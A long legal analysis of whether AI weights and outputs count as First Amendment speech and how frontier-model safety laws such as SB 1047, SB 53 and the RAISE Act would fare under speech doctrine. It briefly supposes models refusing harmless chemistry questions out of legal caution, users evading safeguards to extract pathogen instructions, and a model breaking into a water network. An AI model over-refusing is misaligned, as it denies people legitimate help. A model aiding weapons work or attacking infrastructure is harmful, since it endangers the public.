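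In *Securing the Weights*, an April 2026 conference presentation, Trevino and Nikolich agree with Rozenshtein that weights are mainly functional. They regard sharing weights as conduct, and point out that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that need protection from theft. They would handle outputs separately, based on the rights of the people who receive them. This division would be useful to a court because it could let a state require security for weights without deciding what a chatbot may say.

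### The ruling on 3D-printed gun files

A federal appeals court adopted a test close to Rozenshtein's in February 2026, in a case about files for 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D printing a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. The company and a gun rights group sued.

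The Third Circuit ruled against them. In its opinion, attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), the court accepted that the First Amendment covers some code but excluded "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". It held that the complaint gave too few facts to tell whether the gun files fell into that excluded category. The company had listed many kinds of file together, from plain text about gun laws to technical design formats, and had not said which of the technical files were ready to print. It had also declined the trial court's offer of a chance to add detail.

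Commentators read the ruling in different ways. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said it improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, because the court agreed that code can be speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, called the decision a new test and a new obstacle. Both descriptions are fair, because a company can get past the threshold, but only with evidence about how people use each kind of file.

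A developer that challenged a ban on publishing weights would face the same task. It could show that researchers download weights, take models apart and publish what they find. The state would reply with Kerr's padlock analogy, arguing that people can study any machine and that this does not make the machine speech. The developer would have a stronger First Amendment claim for the source code and technical paper that usually accompany a release.

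The ruling binds federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, but not those in California or New York. It may not last. *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, by Josh C for a firearms news site, reports that the company petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026. The company argues that other appeals courts treat code as speech first and consider its function later, when they weigh the state's reasons. In *Corley*, for example, the government won at that later stage. Under the Third Circuit's approach, by contrast, a state may never have to give its reasons.

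### Salib on outputs, speaker by speaker

A company that keeps its weights private has to base its First Amendment argument on outputs instead. A chatbot's answers look like speech, and by 2023 several scholars had concluded that they must be someone's speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib considers whose speech they might be. Salib teaches law at the University of Houston, advises the Center for AI Safety and was another co-author of the SB 1047 defence.

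The first possible speaker is the developer. Salib argues that people speak through software when they choose a message and work to make the software convey it. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state, did this, as does someone who programs a bot to repost praise of one politician. But the makers of a general-purpose chatbot want it to be able to say almost anything, including things they know nothing about or disagree with. For example, GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably had no message to convey.

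Salib argues that training a model to be polite or to refuse dangerous requests doesn't make its outputs the developer's speech. He compares this to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the girl then says she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother cannot stand, the girl is still speaking for herself.

Users have a better claim to an output once they adopt it as their own. Salib thinks that someone who asks a chatbot for a haiku about fettuccine has not written the haiku, just as someone who asks a friend for one has not. But if the user reads the poem, likes it and posts it, it becomes the user's speech. Safety rules would mostly apply earlier, when the model generates the text. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagrees with Salib and regards the AI as the user's instrument from the start. Mark and Scher lean the same way as Sunstein. They note that a paintbrush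 gives an artist much more control than a prompt gives a user, but doubt that a court would deny protection because a tool is unpredictable.

Under current law, an AI model has no First Amendment rights of its own, however capable it is. Salib points out that Belgians in Belgium lack these rights, though they can speak and contribute to democratic culture. American courts have also refused constitutional rights to animals, including a cat in Georgia whose owners said it could talk.

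The remaining possible speaker is the company. Corporations have speech rights, but Salib argues that these come from the people behind them. On his account, the *New York Times* can defend an article in court because otherwise its writers would lose protection by working for a company. If no person is speaking through a chatbot, the company has no one's rights to assert. This argument holds only if Salib is right about developers and users, since a company could certainly assert its engineers' rights if the outputs were their speech.

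### The rights of people who read the outputs

Salib would give AI outputs some First Amendment protection, because people have an interest in hearing speakers who lack rights of their own and in using AI as a tool for their own speech, for instance to edit an essay. He would protect both interests less strongly than speech itself.

Salib relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) to address the rights of readers and listeners. Stanford had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak, and the government refused him a visa under a law against advocates of communism. The Supreme Court agreed that American professors had an interest in hearing him, but it upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. Sunstein thinks the decision depended on Congress's special power over immigration. Salib answers with *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), a case unrelated to immigration, in which the Court let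 California stop journalists from choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews.

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, regards the audience's interest as probably the strongest reason to protect AI outputs fully. Democratic debate and the search for truth depend on what people can read, whoever or whatever wrote it. Courts have protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the audience. Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no constitutional rights himself. Volokh argues that a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the government would harm readers even if the words had no human speaker.

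This example exposes a weakness in Salib's theory. The Court upheld the law in *Kleindienst* even though it singled out a political doctrine. If the same approach applied to chatbots, it seems a state could restrict what they say about Marxism as long as it offered a plausible reason. Salib would require the reason to be genuine, and he notes that rules against helping with chemical weapons need not mention politics. That makes SB 1047 easier to defend than Volokh's hypothetical law, but it gives readers little protection against a law like Volokh's.

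Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, prefers *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) to *Kleindienst*. Barthold thinks *Kleindienst* favours neither side, since the Court recognised the professors' interest but ruled against them. In *Lamont*, Corliss Lamont wanted to receive a Chinese communist magazine, but a federal law required recipients of such material to confirm in writing that they wanted it. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened the reader's rights. Salib thinks *Lamont* was really about forcing dissidents to identify themselves.

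*Lamont* seems the closest comparison because it concerned text mailed to readers at home, while *Kleindienst* concerned a person at the border and *Pell* concerned discipline in a prison. But the law in *Lamont* burdened readers because of a political viewpoint, so a court could follow the case and still treat a limit on weapons instructions differently.

Barthold anticipates the reply that readers only have a right to whatever remains after the state has regulated the developer. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the ordinance applied even to booksellers who did not know a book's contents. Booksellers would have stocked only books they had inspected, leaving the public with less to read. A developer could similarly argue that a vague safety duty would lead it to make its model refuse harmless chemistry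 questions out of caution. This is probably the best use of readers' rights against a law like SB 1047, because it does not depend on anyone's right to read a recipe for nerve gas.

Users who write with AI have a further claim to protection. Courts have protected the right to film police in public because recordings help people speak later, and Volokh argues that AI tools deserve the same treatment. Salib notes that Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had already argued in 2023 that AI is fully protected as a tool, like the internet and social media. Salib agrees that AI is comparable to a tool but would give it only intermediate protection.

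### Editorial control after Moody

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson also suggested that outputs are often the developer's speech, and the passage in *Moody* on curating other people's posts gave that argument new support. Barthold applies the passage to AI, noting that developers select training data, set training goals and decide what a model should refuse to discuss. When Google's image generator produced racially diverse Vikings and Nazis in 2024, people blamed Google, which changed the system. Barthold takes this as evidence that the public already sees outputs as the product of a company's choices. Volokh compares a developer to a publisher who sets up a newspaper and lets its reporters write the articles.

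*Moody* is uncertain support because the passage, as Barthold acknowledges, was not strictly necessary to the ruling, and because four justices raised doubts about AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model decides which posts qualify. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, asked whether decisions that even a system's programmers do not understand are as expressive as human ones. The justices did not answer these questions, which were about moderating posts but apply with at least as much force to a model that writes the text itself.

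Barthold replies that the law has never required a speaker to choose each item. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston even though they let almost anyone march. Likewise, Jackson Pollock did not decide where every drop of paint would land. Barthold thinks it is enough that a person made a choice somewhere in the process and that the result is expressive.

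Even if a court accepted that generous standard, it would help developers only with some kinds of output. A company that gives its model a particular tone, or a position on contested history, can call the results editorial. That claim is much harder to make about instructions for a pathogen that a user extracts by evading the safeguards, because the company had decided to exclude those instructions. The argument would better fit the developers Volokh mentions who advertise their models as "uncensored", since they choose to leave such material in.

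### Speech without a speaker's intent

*Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), by Atkinson and the AI researchers Hwang and Morrison, goes further than Salib. It argues that outputs are not speech at all, because a model has no intention to communicate. It also concludes that users have little or no right to receive outputs, since a right to listen requires a speaker. The paper covers only general-purpose models. It accepts that an output may count as speech if a developer directs a model to produce a distinct message, but not if the developer merely adds a minor filter.

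Their second step is easier to dispute. Volokh and Barthold can accept that a model intends nothing and still argue that readers learn from its text. Salib agrees with them here, reasoning that people benefit from AI outputs much as they benefit from a foreign scholar's lecture. Mark and Scher are closer to Atkinson and colleagues. They argue that a falling tree does not speak just because someone hears it, but they would protect outputs when a person uses the model to say something.

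Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, they require "speech certainty", meaning that a speaker has to know what is being said as it is said, and no human knows this when a model generates text. Barthold's example of Pollock is an obvious problem for that view, as is any improvising musician. Austin and Levy could respond that Pollock saw the finished canvas before exhibiting it, whereas no one at the company reads a chatbot's answer before the user receives it.

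### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One of the first judicial opinions on chatbot outputs came in a lawsuit against Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III's mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son died, after months of conversations with an AI character on its platform. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, among others. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, refused and allowed claims of negligence and product liability to proceed.

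The ruling was narrower than commentators have sometimes made it sound. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the outputs were speech, which left open whether they were. Branum adds that Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the outputs, so she took readers' interests seriously even though she doubted that there was a speaker. The parties settled in January 2026, before any final decision. The case also concerned liability for harm to one person, so Conway had no reason to consider a statute that regulates a model before its release.

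Conway's doubts drew on Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. Barthold objects that Barrett only asked a question, which Conway and other judges have treated as an answer. That is a reasonable objection to using the concurrence as legal authority. But Conway also thought the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and the outcome shows that a company takes a risk if it assumes a court will find that obvious.

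### Who would have to prove that speech is human

Branum, who works on free expression at CDT, raises a practical objection to all theories that deny protection to outputs. If the First Amendment covers human text but not machine text, somebody has to tell them apart. Suppose a state requires a label on machine-written election advocacy but exempts the same words if a person wrote or adopted them. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later it posts an argument the volunteer has never seen. It is unclear whether the volunteer has adopted the post, and whether the state or the volunteer would bear the burden of proof.

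The available tools are little help in identifying human speech. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of AI text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and researchers have found that detectors wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers more often. Digital records can show that an AI program was used on a file, but not that a person was responsible for the words. A credential can prove that an account belongs to a real person, but that person may still be posting text from a chatbot. Branum fears that platforms and governments will settle for checking identities, which would harm anonymous speech. She thinks courts should instead ask whose rights a law burdens (a user's, a reader's or a developer's) and whether the state can justify the burden.

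The objection is strong against a rule covering everything people post online, but much weaker against the frontier model bills. Branum herself says that regulating a known chatbot provider does not require determining whether an unknown speaker is human. SB 1047 would have regulated model developers, so a court would not have needed a detector to know where the outputs came from.

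## Whether safety duties regulate conduct rather than speech

Even if a court decided that a model's outputs are speech, a state could defend SB 1047 by arguing that the law targets capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or to attack a power grid on its own. The state would say it is regulating a dangerous product and that any effect on expression is a side effect. Courts call such an effect an incidental burden and judge it more leniently, often under the O'Brien test. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the Supreme Court has sometimes been even more lenient, applying something close to rational basis review.

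### The June 2024 argument for SB 1047

The defence of the bill that Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein published in June 2024 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. SB 1047 restricts models because of what they can do, not because of any message they convey.
2. Preventing mass-casualty attacks and similar disasters is a substantial government interest, unrelated to suppressing expression.
3. The restrictions fit that interest well enough, since the state does not have to choose the least restrictive means.
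4. The bill therefore survives intermediate scrutiny.

Salib and colleagues also argue that even if weights or outputs are partly expressive, the dangerous help the bill targets almost certainly belongs to a kind of speech the state may restrict, such as speech integral to a crime.

The first premise is the most disputed. Salib and colleagues point out that courts have upheld limits on distributing source code because of what the code does, and that source code is far more expressive than model weights. They regard a model's outputs as the product of a tool, and say that courts review limits on tools for expression leniently.

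Volokh raised the main objection in *AI Regulation and Free Speech*, a panel discussion by Ohm, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024). A city may restrict bullhorns outside a hospital because they are loud, regardless of what the speaker says. Volokh could think of very few comparable reasons for regulating a language model, and struggled to come up with the example of a tax on its electricity use. He argued that concerns about the safety of language models are nearly always about the harm an answer could cause through what it tells someone. Rozenshtein agreed that safety audits mostly address this kind of harm, but suggested that a court might still apply intermediate scrutiny, as it might to a limit on typewriters. Volokh replied that a tax on typewriters used to convey particular messages would be no easier to justify than any other content-based rule.

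Salib's longer article on AI outputs supports Volokh on this point. Salib writes that effective safety laws have to limit what AI systems may "say", and concedes that the best such laws would struggle in court if outputs were protected speech. So for instructions and advice, the first premise depends heavily on the separate argument that outputs are not speech.

The premise is much stronger when the model does the harm itself. If a model breaks into a water company's network and shuts off the pumps, the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading the model's output, and the state objects to the break-in. SB 1047 covered both this kind of harm and help given to human attackers.

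The second premise, that the state's interest is substantial, is easier to defend. Salib and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has accepted much smaller interests as substantial, including access to broadcast television and preventing petty crime. A challenger would do better to question the evidence that frontier models create the danger, and could quote the California committee staff who called some of the risks scientifically disputed.

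How much evidence the state needs depends on which First Amendment test a court applies. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), which concerned Texas's age checks for pornographic websites, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted two of its earlier cases. In 1968 the Court doubted that New York had scientific proof that sexual magazines harm minors, but it upheld a ban on selling them to minors because that speech was not fully protected. In 2011 it applied strict scrutiny and refused to defer to California's reading of disputed studies on violent video games.

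Salib and colleagues describe two versions of SB 1047 that would fail even intermediate scrutiny. In one, California rejects every developer's safety certification without reading it. In the other, it deliberately sets standards that no developer can meet. Only the second could have arisen under the bill Newsom vetoed, because that bill did not include a certification that the state could reject.

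Salib and colleagues would, however, accept a good-faith test even if no current model could pass it. In their example, experts testing a model get it to design a new bioweapon. Because nobody had a reliable way to stop users from evading safeguards, the developer might have to shelve the model. They compare this to a ban on fires in a dry year, which also stops protesters from burning effigies.

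The comparison shows that a valid law can completely stop one form of expression. But burning an effigy is dangerous for the same reason as burning leaves, whereas only the content of a model's answer makes it dangerous. Banning a model's release also blocks all its answers, nearly all of which would have been harmless.

A court would ask whether the state could have prevented the dangerous answers while restricting fewer of the others. If the model runs on the company's own servers, requiring filters might be enough. If the company publishes the weights, users can remove the filters, so the state may have no milder option. Salib and colleagues accept that the bill would have restricted some open release for this reason.

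**Dangerous assistance.** The fallback argument relies on categories of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. For example, a state can punish an offer to sell illegal drugs as part of the crime, even though the offer is speech. This reasoning is hard to apply to SB 1047 because the developer of a general-purpose model does not intend to help any particular criminal, and the bill would have applied before any criminal had asked for help. Volokh mentions another possible exception, for extremely harmful speech that enables people to make weapons of mass destruction, but says there is very little case law on it.

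### Paradis's case for strict scrutiny

Paradis regards a language model as pure speech and concludes that laws on its size, development or release must survive strict scrutiny. Paradis compares such laws to regulating the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music.

One step in this argument is doubtful, because the Supreme Court usually reserves strict scrutiny for laws that target the content of speech and applies intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, even when they restrict pure speech. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), it let New York City control the volume of concerts in Central Park, although the First Amendment fully protects music. SB 1047's computing threshold is similar to a volume limit because it applies regardless of a model's output, but whether the ban on release applies can depend on what information the model can provide. Paradis's conclusion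 is therefore more convincing for the ban than for the threshold.

Paradis also makes concessions that bring the two sides closer:

- Strict scrutiny has not always been fatal to laws on national security.
- Most algorithms are instructions, so limits on distributing them should face only the O'Brien test.
- A law that forbids AI systems to generate instructions for making illegal drugs, evading taxes or arranging a murder would have support in existing case law.

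Paradis might well have thought a California law defensible if it had forbidden companies to offer a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas. But such a law might not cover a developer who publishes only a model's weights and leaves others to build the chatbot. Paradis's disagreement with Salib and colleagues has the most practical effect in that case.

### Chiles v. Salazar

In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* made it harder for states to defend a restriction on speech as a regulation of conduct. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the ban as it applied to her conversations with clients. The lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct and asked only whether it had a rational basis. The Supreme Court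 reversed by eight votes to one.

The majority held that it does not matter whether a law mostly regulates conduct. What matters is whether it regulates speech in the case at hand. A state can avoid strict scrutiny by calling the effect on speech incidental only if its law meets one of two conditions:

- It restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct.
- It restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content.

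The Court illustrated the second condition with a ban on outdoor fires that also stops a protester from burning a flag. Salib and colleagues' analogy is therefore still legally valid, but it may not fit SB 1047. If outputs are speech, a ban on releasing a model because it explains how to make a weapon would probably fail the second condition, since the danger comes from the explanation's content. NetChoice, the technology trade group, said the ruling ended the "labeling game" in which states reclassify speech as conduct.

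California would have a better chance with the first condition. Chiles's clients wanted to make lawful changes to themselves, whereas making a biological weapon is a crime. But the Court looked for a close causal connection between the speech and a separate crime, such as when speech promotes the sale of contraband. The Hoover Institution notes that the majority cited a brief by Volokh on this exception. The connection is close when a model coaches a user who has announced a plan to kill people, but much looser when a student asks the same model about the same chemistry.

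*Chiles* also affects the fallback argument because of how it describes *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbids material support to foreign terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs in *Holder* wanted to teach such groups how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully, and the government argued this was conduct. The Court disagreed but upheld the law.

Salib and colleagues had listed help to foreign terrorists among the kinds of dangerous speech that the Court lets governments restrict. According to *Chiles*, however, *Holder* was a strict scrutiny case. *Holder* therefore shows that a ban on dangerous assistance can survive strict scrutiny, but not that the state gets an easier test, so it supports Paradis's concession better than Salib and colleagues' fallback. According to *Paxton*, *Holder* is also the only case in which the Court has held that a law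 triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and passed. The Court deferred in *Holder* to the federal executive's judgement on national security and foreign affairs, and California would have a weaker claim to that deference.

The ruling leaves the state some arguments. It concerned a person talking to clients, so anyone who denies that AI outputs are speech can accept all of it. Colorado's law also favoured one viewpoint, because counsellors could affirm a client's identity but could not help to change it. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise a harder question, and that the Court has often been less strict when there is no real danger of official censorship. A ban on help with weapons would apply whatever the user's politics, so it might be treated as neutral. But Kagan dissented in *Paxton*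 and would have applied strict scrutiny to the Texas law because it was based on content, so California could not count on her vote.

Companies have already used *Chiles* to challenge laws on software. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes a suit by RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. New York restricts such software and defended its law partly by arguing that computer code is functional. RealPage replied that, under *Chiles*, the state could not relabel advice as conduct. New York answered that price-fixing conspiracies, unlike counselling, are illegal. In July 2026, RealPage's request for a preliminary injunction was still pending in a federal trial court in New York that could also hear a challenge to the RAISE Act.

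xAI made a similar argument against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. It called the law viewpoint-based because it exempted systems that increase diversity, and content-based because it covered decisions about jobs and housing but not protein folding or computer coding. Colorado repealed the provisions in May 2026. The frontier model laws contain no comparable exemption for a favoured viewpoint, so a developer would have to rely on the argument about content.

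### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

States could use *Paxton* to argue for intermediate scrutiny even when a law depends on content. Texas's law depended on what websites showed, but the Supreme Court compared it to the ban on destroying draft cards in *O'Brien*. The Court reasoned that states may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, so they may also check ages, and the inconvenience to adults is incidental. California could argue that if it may punish people who give weapons instructions to attackers, it may also require developers to test whether their models can give such instructions and to add safeguards, and that any delay for other users is incidental.

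California would first have to show that the instructions belong to an unprotected category. States have restricted minors' access to sexual material since the nineteenth century, but there is no comparable history of restricting AI-generated help with weapons. In *Chiles*, the Court also warned against combining old exceptions into a broader new one. Thayer (2026) argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that *Paxton* weakens AI companies' free speech defence, especially against child safety rules. *Paxton* fits those rules much better than it fits a law on bioweapons.

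Another part of *Paxton* favours developers, because the Court distinguished burdens on access from bans. Adults in Texas could still see the material once they had proved their age, whereas earlier federal laws on internet pornography had effectively suppressed speech between adults and so faced strict scrutiny. SB 1047's testing and safeguard duties look like burdens. Its ban on release looks more like the earlier federal laws, because the public could get nothing from the model until the developer had reduced the risk. The Cato Institute criticised the Court for applying different tests to bans and burdens, but while that distinction stands, developers have a reason to ask for the stricter test.

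### A ban on releasing a dangerous model under both tests

Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can guide someone with a year of college biology through making a deadly pathogen, though the same person would fail with only textbooks and a search engine. State law bars release until the developer fixes the problem. Suppose also that a court regards the model's outputs as speech.

The state has the power to protect public safety and an important reason to use it, so the main dispute under the O'Brien test is whether that reason is unrelated to suppressing expression. The state would argue that it would also ban a machine that made the pathogen by itself, and the developer would respond that this model only provides information. If the judge accepted the state's argument, the ban would probably survive. The state would not have to choose the least restrictive measure or cover every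 dangerous model, so it could exempt those below the computing threshold.

Under strict scrutiny the interest is clearly compelling, but the state would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The developer could suggest several alternatives:

- filtering the model's answers about biology;
- giving full access only to verified researchers;
- making companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders;
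- punishing people who try to make weapons.

The state could reply that its experts had evaded the filters, that screening would miss some orders, and that punishment after a pandemic would come too late. The developer's own test results would be much better evidence than a general forecast about AI. The state would find the computing threshold harder to defend, because it would have to explain why a smaller model with the same ability could stay on the market.

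The ban in this example could survive even strict scrutiny, particularly if the developer wanted to publish the weights. SB 1047 would have been more vulnerable because it applied to any "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, even if tests had not shown that the model could cause it. The outcome would also depend on how much of the ban the developer challenged. Chiles accepted that Colorado's law was valid in many situations and challenged only its effect on talk therapy. A developer could similarly accept a ban on models that carry out cyberattacks and challenge it only for models that answer questions.

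### Duties that still direct conduct

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no ban based on a model's risk, but they require companies to do more than publish documents. The table applies the O'Brien test to the main conduct duties in all three laws, including the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act.

| Duty | Where it appears | Effect on expression | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights and be able to shut the model down | SB 1047 | Little or none | Rational basis, or an easy pass under O'Brien |
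| Do not release a model at unreasonable risk of critical harm | SB 1047, June 2025 RAISE Act | Withholds all of the model's outputs | Contested; strict scrutiny is a serious possibility if outputs are speech |
| Follow the company's own safety framework | SB 1047, SB 53, amended RAISE Act | Depends on what the framework promises | Usually an easy pass; harder if it limits release |
| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | SB 1047, SB 53 | Protects employees' speech | Ordinary employment regulation |
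| Pay a fee towards the regulator's costs | Amended RAISE Act | A possible delay before deployment | Probably passes O'Brien, apart from any prior restraint claim |

Someone who believes that AI outputs are speech could still accept most of these duties. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) argues that many outputs are speech, but that the key question is what a regulation seeks to do and how enforcing it would affect speech. A company that promised to test its security every year and then skipped the tests could hardly claim that skipping them was a form of expression.

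The duty to follow a framework could become more controversial if a company promised not to release any model that reached a certain level of capability, and then released one anyway. The state would be penalising a release, as it would have under SB 1047, but the company would have written the rule. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a newspaper from a lawsuit for naming a source to whom it had promised confidentiality, partly because the newspaper had imposed the restriction on itself. SB 53 is somewhat different, since it requires large developers to have a framework. But they choose their own thresholds and mitigations, and can revise them later, so a developer would find it difficult to argue that the state had decided which models the public may use.

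## Whether safety requirements before release are prior restraints

Some critics of SB 1047 called the bill a prior restraint, the kind of speech rule that American courts distrust most, because it would have kept dangerous models off the market before anyone outside the company had read their output. The label fits a law that makes a company wait for an official's permission, but it fits much less well when the company makes the decision itself.

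### Licences, certificates and liability

Commentators on the bills often run together a government licence, a developer's own certificate and liability after release.

A company that needs a licence has to wait for the state to agree, just as a restaurant that needs a health permit cannot serve its first meal until an inspector approves the kitchen. A certificate is more like a tax return. Taxpayers work out what they owe and sign the form under penalty of perjury, but they don't need the tax office to agree first. Liability works like the law on road accidents. Drivers don't need approval for a journey, but they have to pay if they drive carelessly and hurt someone.

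Courts are most suspicious of licences because an official can suppress speech by refusing an application or failing to act on it. When the state punishes people afterwards, they have at least been able to speak, and the state has to prove its case against them.

The Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Alexander v. United States* (1993). Ferris Alexander owned a chain of adult bookshops and cinemas. After a jury convicted him of obscenity and racketeering offences, the government confiscated the businesses, including their legal stock. Alexander called this a prior restraint, but the Court disagreed because the confiscation punished past crimes and he could still sell other books without anyone's permission. It described prior restraints as orders from officials or judges that forbid particular communications in advance. A statute that bans a kind of speech and punishes violations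 later usually falls outside that description. Such a statute may still be unconstitutional, but courts don't apply the special presumption against prior restraints.

### The Chamber of Progress's argument against SB 1047

On its web page about SB 1047, the Chamber of Progress called the bill a prior restraint "on the creation of speech – in this case, code". The steps of the argument seem to be these:

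1. Code is protected speech.
2. SB 1047 puts conditions on creating an AI model, which is code.
3. The conditions apply before the code exists, so they are a prior restraint.
4. The bill is therefore unconstitutional.

Whether a model counts as speech is a separate dispute. Even if a model is speech, the third step is doubtful, because many laws impose conditions before someone speaks without giving an official the power to stop the speech. For example, a film studio must follow fire regulations before it shoots a scene.

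The page does not identify which provision restrains speech. It is most likely the safety certificate, which the page criticizes at length. The page quotes wording from the 5 June 2024 amendments, which came two weeks after the Senate vote. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that those amendments relaxed the standard for the limited duty exemption, so that developers only had to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities.

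In the California Legislature's 5 June print of the bill, the developer still made the determination itself and sent its certificate to the Frontier Model Division. The division would review certificates, publish summaries and advise the Attorney General about possible violations, but its listed powers did not include approving or rejecting a certificate or delaying a release. If a model was not exempt before training, the developer also had to submit a certificate on its test results, but the deadline was 30 days after release.

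A developer without a certificate could still train and release its model if it took the required precautions. It had to withhold the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. But the developer assessed that risk itself, and the state could challenge its assessment only by suing. The Chamber of Progress also warned that perjury carries up to four years in prison. That penalty is for lying in a certificate, and it does not make the certificate a request for permission.

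The Chamber of Progress (2024) described the bill more accurately in an earlier letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent on 11 March 2024. It made no First Amendment argument and objected to "third-party, after-the-fact liability", which is close to the opposite of a prior restraint. It also called certification before training effectively impossible and predicted that the bill would halt development of covered models.

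This could support a better argument, because a condition that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Under SB 1047, however, a developer that failed to certify had to take precautions instead. Those precautions might also have been impossible for a developer that wanted to publish its weights, and Salib and colleagues accepted that the bill would have restricted some open release. A court would then have to decide whether the ban was justified, but it could apply the O'Brien test or strict scrutiny without calling the ban a prior restraint.

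The Chamber of Progress might have done better to cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young readers and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the listed titles. The Supreme Court treated this as a prior restraint, although distributors did not formally need permission to sell the books.

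Like the commission, the Frontier Model Division would have advised prosecutors but could not have banned anything, and developers without an exemption would have had to follow its guidance. The comparison is imperfect because the division would have issued general standards, while the commission named particular books. It would have been much closer if the division's staff had privately warned a company not to launch a particular model.

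### Orders not to publish

Mark and Scher consider two policies that go further than the state bills. One would require government approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it over the internet. The other would let the government classify AI research as secret, even if private researchers did it. Mark and Scher distinguish between classic and administrative prior restraints, so they expect courts to treat the two policies differently.

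They define a classic prior restraint as a government prohibition on publishing private speech. The leading early case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state court had used a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" publications to shut down Jay Near's newspaper, which accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the order. It accepted that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, but treated such cases as exceptional.

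In 1971 the federal government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused. Mark and Scher point out that the secrecy label alone had not prevented publication, so the government had to go to court. They present the Court's test as allowing the government to block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. That wording comes from a concurrence by Justice Potter Stewart, which one other justice joined. The Court's short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

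In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a trial judge in Wisconsin applied Stewart's wording and ordered the magazine not to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret". The judge reasoned that a nuclear war could destroy the right to life and every other right with it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. One trial judge's decision about the hydrogen bomb is weak support for an order against an AI developer, but it shows that a court may stop publication of technical information if the danger is great enough.

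### Licences with safeguards

Mark and Scher define an administrative prior restraint as a licensing scheme. Courts presume that licences for speech are invalid too, but the state can overcome the presumption more easily if it follows a fair procedure.

The main case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the procedure could take too long and left cinema owners to fight a refusal in court themselves. From *Freedman* and other cases, Mark and Scher derive four safeguards:

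- The law must set clear standards for granting or refusing a licence. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister who had led a civil rights march without a permit, because Birmingham, Alabama, could refuse permits for reasons as loose as "decency" or "convenience".
- Officials must decide promptly. Dallas lost a 1990 case over licences for sexually oriented businesses because its inspectors faced no effective deadline.
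- The applicant must be able to get a court to review a refusal.
- The government must bear the burden of justifying the refusal.

The withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*, the encryption case, shows how a licensing requirement for software can violate the First Amendment. The appeals judges objected that export officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that no court could review a refusal. A well-drafted law requiring approval before release could avoid all three faults.

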